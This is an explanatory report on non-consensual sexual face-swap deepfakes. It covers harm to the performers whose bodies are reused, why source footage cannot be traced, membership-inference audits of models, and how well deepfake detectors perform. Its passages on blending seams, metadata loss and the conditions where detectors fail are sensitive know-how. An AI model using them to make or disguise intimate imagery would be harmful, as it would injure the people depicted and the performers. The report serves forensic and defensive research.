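The site's rules prohibited videos with scenes of rape, abuse or humiliation, but the punishment was only a warning if the original video was "professional porn", and a ban if it wasn't. Whoever wrote the rules evidently expected some of the destination footage to come from outside the professional industry, where it is harder to know whether the people in it consented. A search for terms related to violence and abuse returned 1,017 videos, or 2.37% of the total, but titles and tags don't show whether those scenes were acted.

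Most knowledge about the performers comes from individual cases. Jessica Klein (2026) reported one for MIT Technology Review. In 2023, a woman whom Klein calls Jennifer ran her new professional headshot through a face-recognition program to see whether it would find the pornographic videos she had made in her early twenties. It did, and one of the results showed a woman with a different face.

At first Jennifer thought the woman in the picture was a stranger. Then she recognised the garish background of a video she had shot around 2013. "It's like I'm wearing somebody else's face like a mask," she told Klein. The program had matched the picture to her because her cheekbones, brow and chin were still partly visible, an example of residual identity.

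Jennifer had no reason to expect any of this, and it came to light only through a search that few people would think to make. She describes herself as "a very minor performer" and reasons that if it happened to her, it could happen to anyone who has made pornography. Her case can't show how often this happens, but it makes it unlikely that only famous performers are affected.

Other performers find out from their fans. Corey Silverstein, a lawyer who works for the adult industry, told Klein that devoted fans often recognise a performer's tattoos, scars or birthmarks and tell the performer. Someone with an active following therefore has a fair chance of hearing about a swap. Someone who left the industry ten years ago is much less likely to hear, so the known cases probably under-represent former performers.

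Silverstein has practised since 2006 and says many clients have come to him after recognising their bodies. The first, some 20 years ago, had searched online for a film star and found her own pornographic images with the star's face on them. In the early months of AI face-swapping, the performer Raquel Roper found that somebody had put a famous singer's face into one of her videos. *In Our Own Image* (2019), a talk on synthetic pornography, quotes her objection that this turned her work into something she didn't want it to be.

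It might be possible to count the affected performers. Takedown Piracy, a company that finds unauthorised copies for adult performers and studios, has computed identifying codes for more than half a billion videos. Its chief operating officer, Reba Rocket, told Klein that these codes still match after someone replaces the face. But the company hasn't recorded how many of the copies it finds contain a different face.

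Silverstein also says that performers' bodies have become less common in this material in recent years, at least in identifiable form. Some makers now alter the body too, and many use one generated by a model. His impression comes from clients, who contact him because they recognised something, but it is consistent with the rise of nudifying services and adapters, neither of which needs a particular video. Pornography almost certainly still contributes as training data.

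### Footage that nobody validly agreed to

Performers like Jennifer at least agreed to the original recording, but the producers of the GirlsDoPorn videos deceived or coerced women into appearing in them. The company told women that their videos would go only to private collectors in New Zealand, then published and sold them in the United States. Its owner, Michael Pratt, pleaded guilty in June 2025 to sex trafficking by force, fraud and coercion. He later received 27 years in prison, the longest sentence in the conspiracy so far, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

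In December 2021, a federal judge awarded the rights to all the GirlsDoPorn and GirlsDoToys videos and images to the hundreds of victims who appear in them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Orders GirlsDoPorn and GirlsDoToys Video Rights and $18 Million in Restitution* (2021). Ownership gives the women grounds to demand that a site remove a copy, but it doesn't help them find the copies.

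While Pratt was still a fugitive, reporters at Vice downloaded several image collections circulating among makers of deepfake pornography and found stills from GirlsDoPorn videos, alongside thousands of pictures from a Czech company whose staff the police had charged with trafficking and rape. According to Vice's *Frankenstein's Monster*, people were using these collections to train models that generate pictures of nude women who don't exist. One of these people described his output as millions of "actresses" whom others could insert into deepfake pornography.

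This reuse is less direct than in Jennifer's case. Her video was the destination footage itself, and she could recognise the room. A still from GirlsDoPorn was one of thousands of training pictures, and the generated woman may not resemble anyone in particular. If the generated body is then used in a face-swap, a viewer cannot connect the video with a trafficking case.

One developer who used the collections knew that some of the pictures came from GirlsDoPorn. He wrote that he couldn't verify the story behind hundreds of thousands of images and wasn't sure anyone could filter exploitative material out of a collection taken from the web. He closed the project after Vice contacted him and the platforms that hosted his work. The collections were free to download, and other people were also using them.

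The difference between the two kinds of footage is enormous for a performer but may be invisible to a person making a swap. GirlsDoPorn videos appeared on mainstream sites next to ordinary pornography, and the women's apparent willingness was part of the deception, so somebody who used one as destination footage wouldn't necessarily know that it recorded a crime.

### Who counts as a victim

Journalists and performers have argued for years that public debate overlooks the person whose body appears in a face-swap. 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can't Leave Sex Workers Behind* says that every deepfake involves at least two people, though the usual account treats the person whose face is used as the only victim. The other is almost always a sex worker, who makes a living with her body and chooses carefully whom to share it with. The count of two is right for face-swaps but fits nudifying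 less well.

The argument depends on how far a performer's consent to the original scene extends. Jennifer told Klein that it felt terrible to know she was "part of somebody else's abuse". Some older contracts let the publisher use the footage with any technology invented later, but Silverstein points out that the parties had in mind changes such as the move from videotape to DVD, which did not alter the content.

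The harm to the performer may differ in severity and form from the harm to the person depicted. Her name is rarely attached to the swapped video, so she is unlikely to lose a job or a relationship over it, as the person depicted can. She also made the original scene for the public, whereas the person depicted never made one. But neither point settles the question of consent, and a performer loses money when pirated copies of her work draw viewers away from her own pages, whether or not anyone knows her name.

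We don't know how the harm to performers compares with the harm to the people depicted. Surveys of the people depicted have thousands of respondents, while the evidence on performers comes from press interviews with those who chose to speak and from what lawyers hear from clients. Nobody has tried to collect figures on how many performers are affected, so the lack of figures doesn't mean the number is small.

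The omission is easiest to see when the new face belongs to nobody. 404 Media's *AI Influencers Are Deepfaking Their Faces Onto Real Women's Bodies* describes accounts that take videos from little-known creators and replace their faces with an AI-generated one, to build a following for a woman who doesn't exist. A reader and a friend had found a handful of these accounts, so the scale is unclear. Anyone who identifies victims only by their faces will find none in these videos, though the accounts have taken real women's work and bodies.

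Face-swaps are also made from ordinary footage. Fortune (2024) interviewed Suarez, who earns her living by modelling and promoting products to nearly 500,000 followers. Viewers kept sending her videos that looked like hers but had another face. The viewers recognised the background because she had filmed most of her videos in her parents' home.

Performers can also have their faces used in swaps. Sex workers made up 65 of the 1,942 people whom Han and colleagues looked up, and 2,975 of the 34,440 celebrity models in *Deepfakes on Demand* had a tag identifying the person as a porn performer. Some performers told Klein they fear that AI versions of them are doing things on screen that they have always refused to do. Tanya Tate, another performer, learned while chatting with a fan on a sexting app that he had sent $20,000 to a scammer posing as her with an AI-generated likeness. She later found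 out that the same thing had happened to several men, some of whom blamed her for their losses.

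## Why the finished video and the model do not reveal their origins

A finished face-swap doesn't come with a list of its source material. An investigator could try to reconstruct one from the records around the files or from the model that made the video, but both attempts tend to fail, for different reasons.

### Harmless pictures and lost records

Collecting source footage gives nobody a reason to object. A picture of a politician at a lectern is the same whether a newspaper or a deepfake maker saves it. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) reviewed the technical measures against NCII listed by NIST, the US standards agency, such as filtering training data and matching files against lists of known images. They argue that these measures suit child abuse material much better than adult material. Any sexual picture of a child is illegal, and law enforcement agencies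 already hold databases of known ones, but a picture of an adult doesn't show whether she consented. Their argument is about sexual images, but it applies even more strongly to source footage, which isn't sexual.

A filter could check for particular faces instead, but it would also stop a film-maker who has an actor's permission, because the permission isn't in the picture. A hosted service can refuse sexual destination footage, which prevents some swaps but doesn't show where a face came from. Many of the tools, as Ding and Suresh point out, exist specifically to make sexual images, so their developers have little reason to add a filter.

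*Privacy in Image Datasets* (Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a concept from privacy theory, "contextual integrity", that helps explain the difficulty. People share a picture with certain expectations about who will use it and how, and moving it to a setting where those expectations don't hold violates their privacy. For example, the researchers found pregnancy ultrasounds, which parents post for friends and family, in a public dataset for training image models. On this view the violation is the move itself, so software that inspects only the picture can't detect it.

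A file's metadata, the information stored alongside the pixels, might show where a picture came from. Cameras usually save the time and the device, and sometimes the place. But face-swapping software first finds the face, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and saves the crop as a new image, normally without the old metadata. The crop also removes the studio backdrop, broadcaster's logo and caption that a viewer would use to recognise an interview. Screenshots never had the camera's metadata, and many platforms delete it at upload.

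The last step re-encodes the whole video, so any metadata in the result describes the program that wrote the file or, at best, the destination footage. Cryptographic signatures can protect metadata against forgery, but they don't prevent its removal.

Repeated sharing breaks the chain of custody, the documented record of who held an item and what they did to it. Each repost is usually a new file with a new date, so the earliest copy an investigator finds may not be the first. Someone who downloads a ready-made faceset may also not know which interviews its pictures came from. Even a complete copy of the MrDeepFakes forum would probably lack most of these pictures, because members usually shared facesets as links.

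None of this destroys the original footage. The interview is often still online, so an investigator can try to match its pixels with those in the video, though this is a separate technique with its own limits.

Much of the work also happens where no company keeps records. A home computer can train a per-person model or an adapter and make the swap without uploading the pictures. When a large model-sharing site removed its models of real people in May 2025, it probably pushed some production onto private machines. The removal also eliminated a public record of whom people were making models of.

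Computer-vision datasets are far better documented than the material used in sexual face-swaps, yet people still can't trace their own pictures through them. In *From Human to Data to Dataset*, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers collect images from websites, public places and public records, turn them into datasets, distribute them and sometimes retract them. They identified two connected barriers for the people pictured, awareness and control. People usually don't know that a dataset includes them, so they can't object. Someone who does find out can rarely get the picture back from everyone who has downloaded it.

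The study analyses practices, so it doesn't show how often a search for a dataset's origin will fail. But the datasets it covers generally have named makers and a published description, while a faceset on an anonymous forum typically has neither.

### Training data or input

Obtaining the model may help an investigator more than having only the finished video, depending on how the person's pictures entered the model.

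A per-person model or an adapter is trained on pictures of the person depicted, and those pictures change its parameters. A single-image swap uses the photograph only as an input and leaves the model file unchanged. Even an audit that correctly listed every picture in the training data would therefore not include the photograph.

Suppose two people download the same general model. One uses it to put a colleague's face into a sexual video, and the other never uses it. Their copies of the model remain identical, so no examination of the copies could show which person made the video.

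A positive audit result could mislead. An audit might well find a famous actor's photographs in a general model's training data. That would show that the developer had used them, perhaps years earlier, but not that anyone had made a particular video with the model. For a private person, the audit would probably find nothing, which would be just as uninformative.

A complete audit of a per-person autoencoder would find the performer as well, since it trains on both facesets.

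Auditing is becoming harder because single-image swaps, which made private people easier to target, leave no trace of the photograph in the model.

### Membership inference

If the pictures were used as training data, an auditor without the developer's records can look for statistical traces of them. Membership inference tests whether a given item was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, set out the basic version for models that sort data into categories. They trained a second model to distinguish the first model's predictions on its training data from its predictions on other data.

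Image generators need a different measure. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that software has added to a picture, and it usually does this a little better for pictures it was trained on. The auditor takes a picture x, adds noise ε, has the model predict that noise, and computes the error:

ℓ(x) = |ε − ε_θ(x_t)|²

Here x_t is the noisy picture and ε_θ(x_t) is the model's prediction. A low error suggests that x was in the training data.

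How low is low enough? Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, treat this as a test between two hypotheses. Under H₀ the developer trained the model without x, and under H₁ the developer included it. The natural statistic is the likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = p(ℓ(x) | H₁) / p(ℓ(x) | H₀)

If the observed error would be 20 times as likely with x in the training data as without it, Λ is 20. The auditor flags the picture when Λ exceeds a chosen threshold. A flag on a picture that wasn't in the training data is a false positive. By a standard result in statistics, no other test based on the same error finds more training pictures at the same false positive rate. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also causes the auditor to miss more training pictures.

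To compute Λ, the auditor has to know how the error varies among models trained with x and among models trained without it. Training enough image generators to find out takes an enormous amount of computation, so most published tests use a score that requires less.

The plain error is a poor score because some pictures are simply easier than others. A blank wall that the model has never seen can produce a lower error than a crowded street from its training data. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, found that in one small generator the errors for training pictures and other pictures overlapped by 45% even at the most favourable noise level. For models that somebody has fine-tuned, they correct for difficulty by subtracting the original model's error:

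r(x) = log ℓ_fine-tuned(x) − log ℓ_original(x)

A picture that is hard for both models scores near zero. One that became much easier during fine-tuning gets a clearly negative score and was probably in the fine-tuning data. If the original model isn't available, Joseph and Hoshen compare the error at one noise level with the errors at a lower and a higher level in the same model, because difficulty changes slowly between noise levels, while training mainly affects the error in a narrower range.

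Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, use captions instead. They keep the noisy picture fixed, replace its original caption with others, and measure whether moving the model's prediction toward the one it makes with the new caption would reduce the error. If the picture was in the training data, training has already fitted the model to it with its original caption, so there is less room to reduce the error.

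All these scores require the auditor to feed chosen noisy pictures into the model and read its noise predictions, which researchers call grey-box access. Anyone with a copy of an adapter and the generator it belongs to has this access and more. A commercial service that returns only finished images gives black-box access, so tests of it have to work from the images alone.

### How often the tests are right

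The table shows the share of training pictures that recent tests detected at a fixed false-positive rate. Dividing that share by the false-positive rate gives the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds that a picture was in the training data.

| What the test was run on | Source | Access | Training pictures found | False-positive rate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
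| Fine-tuned generator, original model available | Joseph and Hoshen | Noise predictions of both models | 97–99.8% | 1% | 97–100 |
| Fine-tuned generator, original model not available | Joseph and Hoshen | Noise predictions | 29–56% | 1% | 29–56 |
| Fine-tuned generators, captions known | Cha and colleagues | Noise predictions | 13–72% | 1% | 13–72 |
| Small generator trained only on faces | Do and Alabi | Noise predictions | 19% | 1% | 19 |
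| Large generator, original training data | Cha and colleagues | Noise predictions | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| Large generators, original training data | Qi and colleagues | Finished images | 14–18% | 5% | 3–4 |

Fine-tuning repeats a small number of pictures many times, so each leaves a much stronger trace than a picture used in the original training, which covers hundreds of millions or billions of pictures and retains hardly any trace of each. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, got the figures in the last row by rewording a picture's caption and checking whether the generated images still resembled the picture. A flag from this test only triples or quadruples the odds that a picture was in the training data, which is weak evidence about a single photograph.

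None of these studies tested a face-swapping model, so the closest evidence comes from generators trained on faces. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports identifying all the training pictures while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of other pictures, in experiments on faces and medical images, but the test became less effective as the training set grew. In *DIME*, Do and Alabi (2026) tested a small generator trained on 30,000 celebrity photographs and identified only 19% of the training pictures with their best score.

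Black-box tests can work reasonably well on generators fine-tuned on faces. Pang and Wang (2023), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, generated images from a photograph's caption and measured how closely the images resembled the photograph. In their best experiment, a random training photograph scored higher than a random photograph from outside the training set 95% of the time. This measure, called AUC, is 50% for guessing. Holme, Storgaard and Bigdeli (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Face Images Against Fine-Tuned Latent Diffusion Models*, also found black-box testing viable for sets of face images. But a test with a high AUC can still produce many false positives, so a high AUC is weak evidence that a particular accusation is correct.

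Pang and Wang also tried their test on seven fine-tuned models from a public sharing site, each of which imitated an art style, and got AUCs between 86% and 91%. They had no lists of the training pictures, so they counted images in the right style as training data. The experiment therefore shows that the test can recognise a style, which isn't quite the same as identifying the pictures used in training.

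Results also vary a lot between laboratories. Using an older caption-based test, Cha and colleagues found 6% of the training pictures and Joseph and Hoshen found 47%, although both teams had fine-tuned the same generator on photographs from the same collection. The length of training and the details of the test presumably explain most of the difference, and an auditor wouldn't know how long a stranger's model had been trained.

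The near-perfect rates in the table may also not hold for adapters, because Joseph and Hoshen fine-tuned the generator's whole denoising network, whereas an adapter changes far fewer numbers. Luo, Xu and colleagues do report, in *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation Against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models*, that generators with LoRA adapters are vulnerable to membership inference too.

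### One woman's photographs and a thousand adapters

Suppose an auditor has 30 photographs of one woman and copies of 1,000 adapters, exactly one of which was trained on those photographs. The auditor's test finds 30% of training pictures with a 1% false-positive rate, about as well as Joseph and Hoshen's test did on two of its three datasets without the original model.

If the auditor tests a single photograph on all 1,000 adapters, the test will wrongly flag about ten of the 999 that were not trained on it. The right adapter has a 30% chance of being flagged, so on average only about 3% of the flags are correct.

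Testing all 30 photographs takes 30,000 tests. If the auditor lists an adapter as a suspect after one flagged photograph, each wrong adapter has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of being listed, and the list will contain about 260 of them. The auditor can do far better by listing an adapter only if the test flags at least five of the 30 photographs. If the results for different photographs are independent, the expected number of wrong adapters on the list then falls to about 0.01, and the chance of listing the right one is 97%.

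Combining pictures does improve real tests. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the AUC rose from about 66% for single pictures to over 95% for sets of 30. But the calculation above depends on the photographs giving independent results and on the false-positive rate really being 1%, and there are good reasons to doubt both.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests for whether a picture was used to train a model often wrongly flag pictures that only resemble the training pictures. They imagine an auditor who presents such a test to a judge and loses credibility when the other side demonstrates these errors.

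With photographs of faces, this kind of mistake is sometimes harmless. If the maker used one frame of an interview and the auditor tests the next, the flag is technically wrong but the conclusion about the woman is right. The mistake is serious if the training pictures show her sister, or a colleague photographed at the same event. The test may then flag many of the 30 photographs together, and the five-photograph rule offers little protection.

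The uncertainty about the false-positive rate is harder to fix. In a laboratory, researchers know which pictures they left out of the training data. For a stranger's model, Zhang and colleagues argue that the right comparison is with the same model trained without the woman's photographs, and no such model exists. Testing newer photographs that can't have been in the training data isn't a proper substitute, because they may differ in other ways, such as the camera or her hairstyle. If the true rate for her face were 10% per photograph instead of 1%, the five-photograph rule would wrongly list about 175 adapters.

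Their argument is mainly about large commercial models, which are too expensive to retrain, and I think it is weaker for adapters.

Training a face-swap model takes little computation, so an auditor could train hundreds on other people's pictures and count how often the test flags this woman's photographs. The auditor would still have to guess what kind of pictures the maker used and how long the maker trained the model.

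Zhang and colleagues also describe evidence with a firmer basis. Before publishing a picture, its owner can add a mark, called a canary, chosen at random from N possible marks. If the chosen mark later ranks among the k marks that a model fits best, this is evidence that the model was trained on the picture, with a false-positive rate of at most k/N. With 1,000 possible marks and k = 10, that rate is at most 1%, and the test requires no retraining. Because the mark must be added before publication, the method cannot help with photographs that are already online. A generated image that reproduces a training picture almost exactly is also strong evidence, since this is very unlikely to happen by chance.

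The woman may not have the exact pictures the maker used, especially if they are frames from somebody else's video. *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) therefore addresses whether the training data included any pictures of a person, rather than a particular photograph.

### What seized computers and shared files still show

To test whether an adapter was made to imitate a particular woman, an investigator can run it and use identity embeddings to compare the resulting face with her photographs. This requires little statistical analysis. If she is a celebrity, the investigator would also have to check that the generator can't already draw her without the adapter. Membership inference is then useful for working out which pictures the maker used. If they include photographs that she sent to only three people, that could help identify the maker.

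A per-person autoencoder may reveal even more, including the performer's face, which the video hides. The video shows the face drawn by the decoder for the person depicted, but a complete model file also contains the decoder that learned to rebuild the performer's face. Running a suitable frame through that second decoder should show roughly what the performer looks like. This is inferred from the architecture rather than drawn from a reported case, and it works only if the maker kept both decoders.

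What a model can reveal about footage depends on whether the footage was training data or input, but a search of the computer that ran the model may find both. Per-person training can leave behind the downloaded clips, thousands of cropped faces, the destination footage and several saved versions of the model. A single-image swap leaves much less, though the photograph and the original sexual video may still be on the disk. If the maker used an online service, its operator may have kept the upload.

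Sharing also creates evidence, because someone who knows the interview or film may recognise the pictures in a shared faceset. Public requests, such as those on MrDeepFakes or to Grok on X, can record where the pictures came from and who wanted the result.

When a training dataset is public, an auditor can search it. Lohanimit and colleagues searched 400 million web images for ultrasounds by comparing embeddings with 22 example pictures and 100 written descriptions, and by training classifiers. They found 833, some of which showed names, locations, dates or phone numbers. An auditor could use identity embeddings to search for one person's face in a similar way, but would still find only training data.

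Ordinary evidence also makes the statistical tests more useful. A flag that multiplies the odds by 30 raises a chance of 1 in 1,000 to only about 3%. But if the police find one adapter on the computer of a man who had access to the woman's photographs, and already think there is a 50% chance that he used them, the same flag raises that chance to about 97%, provided the false-positive rate is right.

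## Detecting that a face has been swapped

A detector analyzes the video itself, so it doesn't need the lost records. It usually crops the faces from a few dozen frames and computes a score for how likely it is that software made or altered them. Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold and treats any video that scores above it as fake.

Researchers mostly report the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine video (50% for guessing). As in membership inference, a detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms.

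### What detectors look for

Most face-swapping software computes only the inner face and then blends it into the original frame:

y = M × s + (1 − M) × x

Here s is the computed face, x is the frame, and M is a mask that falls from 1 inside the face to 0 outside it. A network generated the pixels inside the seam, and a camera recorded those outside it. Their noise, sharpness and colour rarely match exactly, and a detector can learn to find the mismatch.

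A detector trained on finished fakes may learn the traces peculiar to the programs that made them. Training on self-blended images avoids this. The training software takes one genuine photograph, makes two slightly different versions, for example by changing the colour of one, and blends the face from one version into the other. The result has a seam but no swapped face. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) explains that this imitates the traces of blending without using any real forgeries.

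*The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026; "alpha" is the usual name for M) proposes that deepfake detectors use traces of compositing as a shortcut. If so, they should do much worse on video generated entirely by a model, because it has no seam.

A second family of detectors compares neighbouring frames to find the flicker that software can leave when it swaps each frame separately. *One Detector to Rule Them All* (Tariq, Lee and Woo, 2021) describes a network that takes five consecutive frames and carries information from each one to the next.

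Other detectors look for traces that are easier to measure as frequencies. Any picture is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine texture, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each:

F(u, v) = sum over all pixels of x(p, q) × e^(−2πi(up/W + vq/H))

In this formula, x(p, q) is the brightness of the pixel in column p and row q, and W and H are the picture's width and height. The size of F(u, v) is the strength of a pattern that repeats u times across the picture and v times down it. Generators build a picture by repeatedly enlarging smaller maps, which can leave a faint regular grid. A viewer won't notice the grid, but it produces peaks in the size of F(u, v) at particular values of u and v. One recent detector applies the same idea to time by measuring how quickly each pixel's brightness rises and falls over the clip.

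If investigators know who the video is supposed to show, they can also compare it with genuine footage of that person. A face-swap keeps the performer's movements, so software can measure how the supposed subject tilts her head or moves her mouth as she talks in genuine interviews, then check whether the person in the video moves the same way. Sexual footage, however, may contain little of the speech in which such habits show. The method works best for politicians and presenters, who have hours of footage. A private person may have only a few photographs, and *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) lists checking suspect images against so few references as an open problem.

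Many of the strongest recent detectors are built on large vision models that were first trained on general images, often by matching them with captions, and then adapted to faces. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) compared video detectors on 1,000 videos from ten datasets, and the detectors built on such models were among the best.

The newest designs add a language model that explains its verdict. *VRAG-DFD* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a database of about 18,000 notes on genuine and manipulated faces from FaceForensics++, a research collection from 2019. A note on a fake names a region of the face and describes what is wrong with it, such as lips without texture. For a new picture, a conventional detector finds the most similar faces in the database and passes their notes to the language model. The model first describes the picture independently, then weighs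 the notes for and against, and then decides. Some of its training examples contain misleading notes, so that it learns to reject them.

An explanation gives an investigator something to check. But a commercial language model generated the notes and worked examples for this system, and a fluent description of blurred lips doesn't prove that the system based its verdict on them. General-purpose language models without such training still perform worse than specialised detectors, according to Miyachi and Uys.

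### The first large tests

In 2020 Facebook ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest to detect deepfakes, using videos of actors who had agreed to have their faces manipulated. The organisers, Dolhansky and colleagues, released more than 100,000 swapped clips for training and kept 10,000 videos, some of them deepfakes from the internet, hidden for the final ranking. The contest drew more than 2,000 scored entries. The organisers found that a model trained only on their actors could work on deepfakes from the internet, but they still called detection "an unsolved problem".

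The following year Pu and colleagues tested seven published detectors on the face-swaps they had collected from YouTube and Bilibili. They reported the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes found (recall) with the share of flagged videos that really are fake (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best of the seven reached 77%. The model that had won Facebook's contest reached 81%, with a precision of 71%. Those two figures imply a recall of about 94%, so it found nearly all the fakes, but 29% of what it flagged as fake was real.

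Tariq and colleagues found that their detector worked much better when they trained it on more types of manipulation. On 200 deepfakes from the internet, it had an F1 score of about 51% when trained on one type. A version trained first on a different type, then on just ten videos from each of four others, reached 94%. Older detectors improved less.

### Videos from circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) remains the main test on material that people shared. It collects 45 hours of video that users of social media and of a free detection service flagged as possibly manipulated in 2024. A team labelled the video by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and examining the media for signs of AI.

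Three open-source video detectors had scored 87% to 96% on the datasets in their original publications, but their AUCs in this test were 50%, 51% and 63%, so two of the three did hardly better than guessing. The paper's summary gives the average drop as 50%, and later papers repeat that figure, but the scores in its table show an average drop of about 41%.

More relevant training data helped again. After Chandra and colleagues trained the best of the three on 60% of the collection, its AUC on the rest rose to 82%. The best commercial detector, tested in December 2024, had an AUC of 79% and classified 78% of videos correctly. The researchers estimate, from how often their own labellers agreed, that human analysts would get at least 90% right. But the labellers could look up where a video came from, so the estimate doesn't show that people are better than software at detecting fakes by eye.

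Detectors were 31% less accurate on videos in which only some of the faces were fake than on other videos, and a gap of about 17% remained after the extra training. This matters for sexual face-swaps because sexual footage often shows more than one person, and a maker may replace just one of the faces.

Newer tests on other material have had broadly similar results. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on real political deepfakes shared since 2018. Paid detectors did better than free ones, but all had difficulty, particularly with video. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 deepfake images with modern methods to imitate real conditions. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60%.

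The highest recent score on the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* videos is 82%, which Miyachi and Uys reported in July 2026 for the April version of their detector. Both work for BitMind, which sells it. They compare this score with 79% for the best commercial detector, but that detector was more than a year old by then, so we don't know how its current version would score. They also report that their detector found only 24% of the fakes when the threshold was set to flag 1% of genuine videos.

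Miyachi and Uys, who continually retrain their detector on new fakes, argue that detectors fail mainly because they go out of date. On videos from generators absent from an older version's training data, that version had an AUC of 86% and the latest had 94%. The retraining seems to work, although the company chose the comparison.

Detectors do much better on face-swaps that researchers made for testing. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors from 2025 and 2026 on *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a collection of face-swaps and animated faces, and on its own collection of wholly generated clips of people speaking. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, so both collections were new to them.

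| Videos | Detectors | AUC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swaps and animated faces made by researchers | Nine from 2025–26 | 76–94% | Shykula and colleagues |
| Wholly generated clips | The same nine | 44–70% | Shykula and colleagues |
| Circulated in 2024 | Three open-source detectors | 50–63% | Chandra and colleagues |
| Circulated in 2024 | The best of those three, after training on part of the collection | 82% | Chandra and colleagues |
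| Circulated in 2024 | Best commercial detector, December 2024 | 79% | Chandra and colleagues |
| Circulated in 2024 | BitMind's detector, April 2026 | 82% | Miyachi and Uys |

The drop on generated clips fits the blending hypothesis, but old training data could also cause it. Retraining on newer data can improve detection, but not reliably. Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on clips from one modern generator at a time and tested it on all seven generators in their collection. The average AUC rose from 76% to 82%, barely changed, or fell to 72%, depending on which generator supplied the training clips.

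Which family of detector is best also depends on the test. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* states that the leading single-frame detectors outperform those based on time or frequency. On *Celeb-DF++*, however, the two detectors that compare frames scored highest, at 94% and 92%, while the best single-frame detector scored 90%.

People are also poor at spotting face-swaps. Shykula and colleagues showed muted five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, who recognised 74.5% of the fakes from *Celeb-DF++* overall. Adding up the results for the eight face-swapping methods gives 231 correct answers out of 394, or 59%, compared with 83% for the animated faces. The volunteers also called about a quarter of the genuine clips fake. Face-swaps are probably harder to recognise because nearly everything in them, including the movement, comes from a real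 recording.

Sharing makes detection harder still, because platforms shrink and compress uploads. On still images, the AUC of BitMind's detector fell from 94% for the originals to 86% after compression and 80% after shrinking. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) simulated sharing generated news footage and found that verdicts shifted towards "real".

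### Has anyone tested a detector on sexual footage?

No one appears to have published a measurement of how accurately any detector identifies sexual face-swap videos, even though the field began with such videos.

Raza sorted 438 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Of these, 276 were about face-swaps and talking-head videos of public figures, and one was about non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of private people. None of the 13 most cited test collections covered NCII. Raza also found no paper that trained a detector on a standard face collection and then tested it on NCII.

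The count has gaps because Raza categorized papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts, covered few papers from security conferences, and left out 2026. The categories also depend partly on who is depicted, so Raza might have counted a test on sexual videos of celebrities as research on public figures. The studies that collected deepfakes from the internet don't fill these gaps, because Pu and colleagues excluded pornography and Tariq and colleagues describe their 200 videos as non-pornographic.

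The closest thing to a test is a study of sexual imagery on 4chan. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, ran a commercial detector on sexual images posted there in early 2026, and it classed 13,539 of them as AI-generated. They used the detector to sort the images and didn't measure how often it was wrong. Because it could miss photographs in which software had changed only the clothed parts of the body, they trained a second classifier on 206 images, and this picked out another 2,363. They didn't run a detector on the 8,203 videos. They checked 200 by hand, found that more than 98% were AI-generated, and counted all the videos as AI-generated.

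The main obstacle is that a test set would consist of abusive material. Researchers would have to copy intimate images of people who never agreed to them, then share those images so that other laboratories could repeat the test. Both the person whose face is used and the performer whose body is shown have reason to object. Researchers often can't verify ages either, and Raza points out that they cannot lawfully collect AI-generated sexual images of children at all. Even ordinary nude images are hard to find in usable form. *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics* (2024) found no ready-made public dataset of them and used frames from pornographic videos instead.

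Tariq and colleagues took precautions even with non-sexual videos, which gives an idea of the difficulty. They read the frames directly from the websites without storing the videos, used only the cropped faces, and consulted their university's ethics board and a law professor.

According to Raza, publishing habits also discourage tests on restricted material. Reviewers know the standard collections and can compare a new score with old ones, whereas a researcher with restricted material has to justify the whole test. Raza suggests sending the detector to an organisation that already holds the images and releasing only the scores. Another suggestion is to stage test images with consenting adults, though these would give only a lower bound on how hard detection is.

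Scores on ordinary face-swaps are more likely to overstate than understate how well existing detectors would do on sexual ones. *Media Intelligence Platform* reports that missed faces and unstable tracking significantly reduce accuracy, and faces in sexual footage are probably turned away or partly hidden more often than in interviews. Still, a sexual face-swap usually has the same seam as any other, and the lack of tests isn't evidence that detectors would fail.

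### When most videos are genuine

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the videos it flags. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both genuine and fake videos. It flags 95 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine videos, so only about 16% of the 590 flagged videos are fake.

In general, if p is the share of videos that are fake, t the share of fakes that the detector flags, and f the share of genuine videos that it flags, then

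share of flagged videos that are fake = t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

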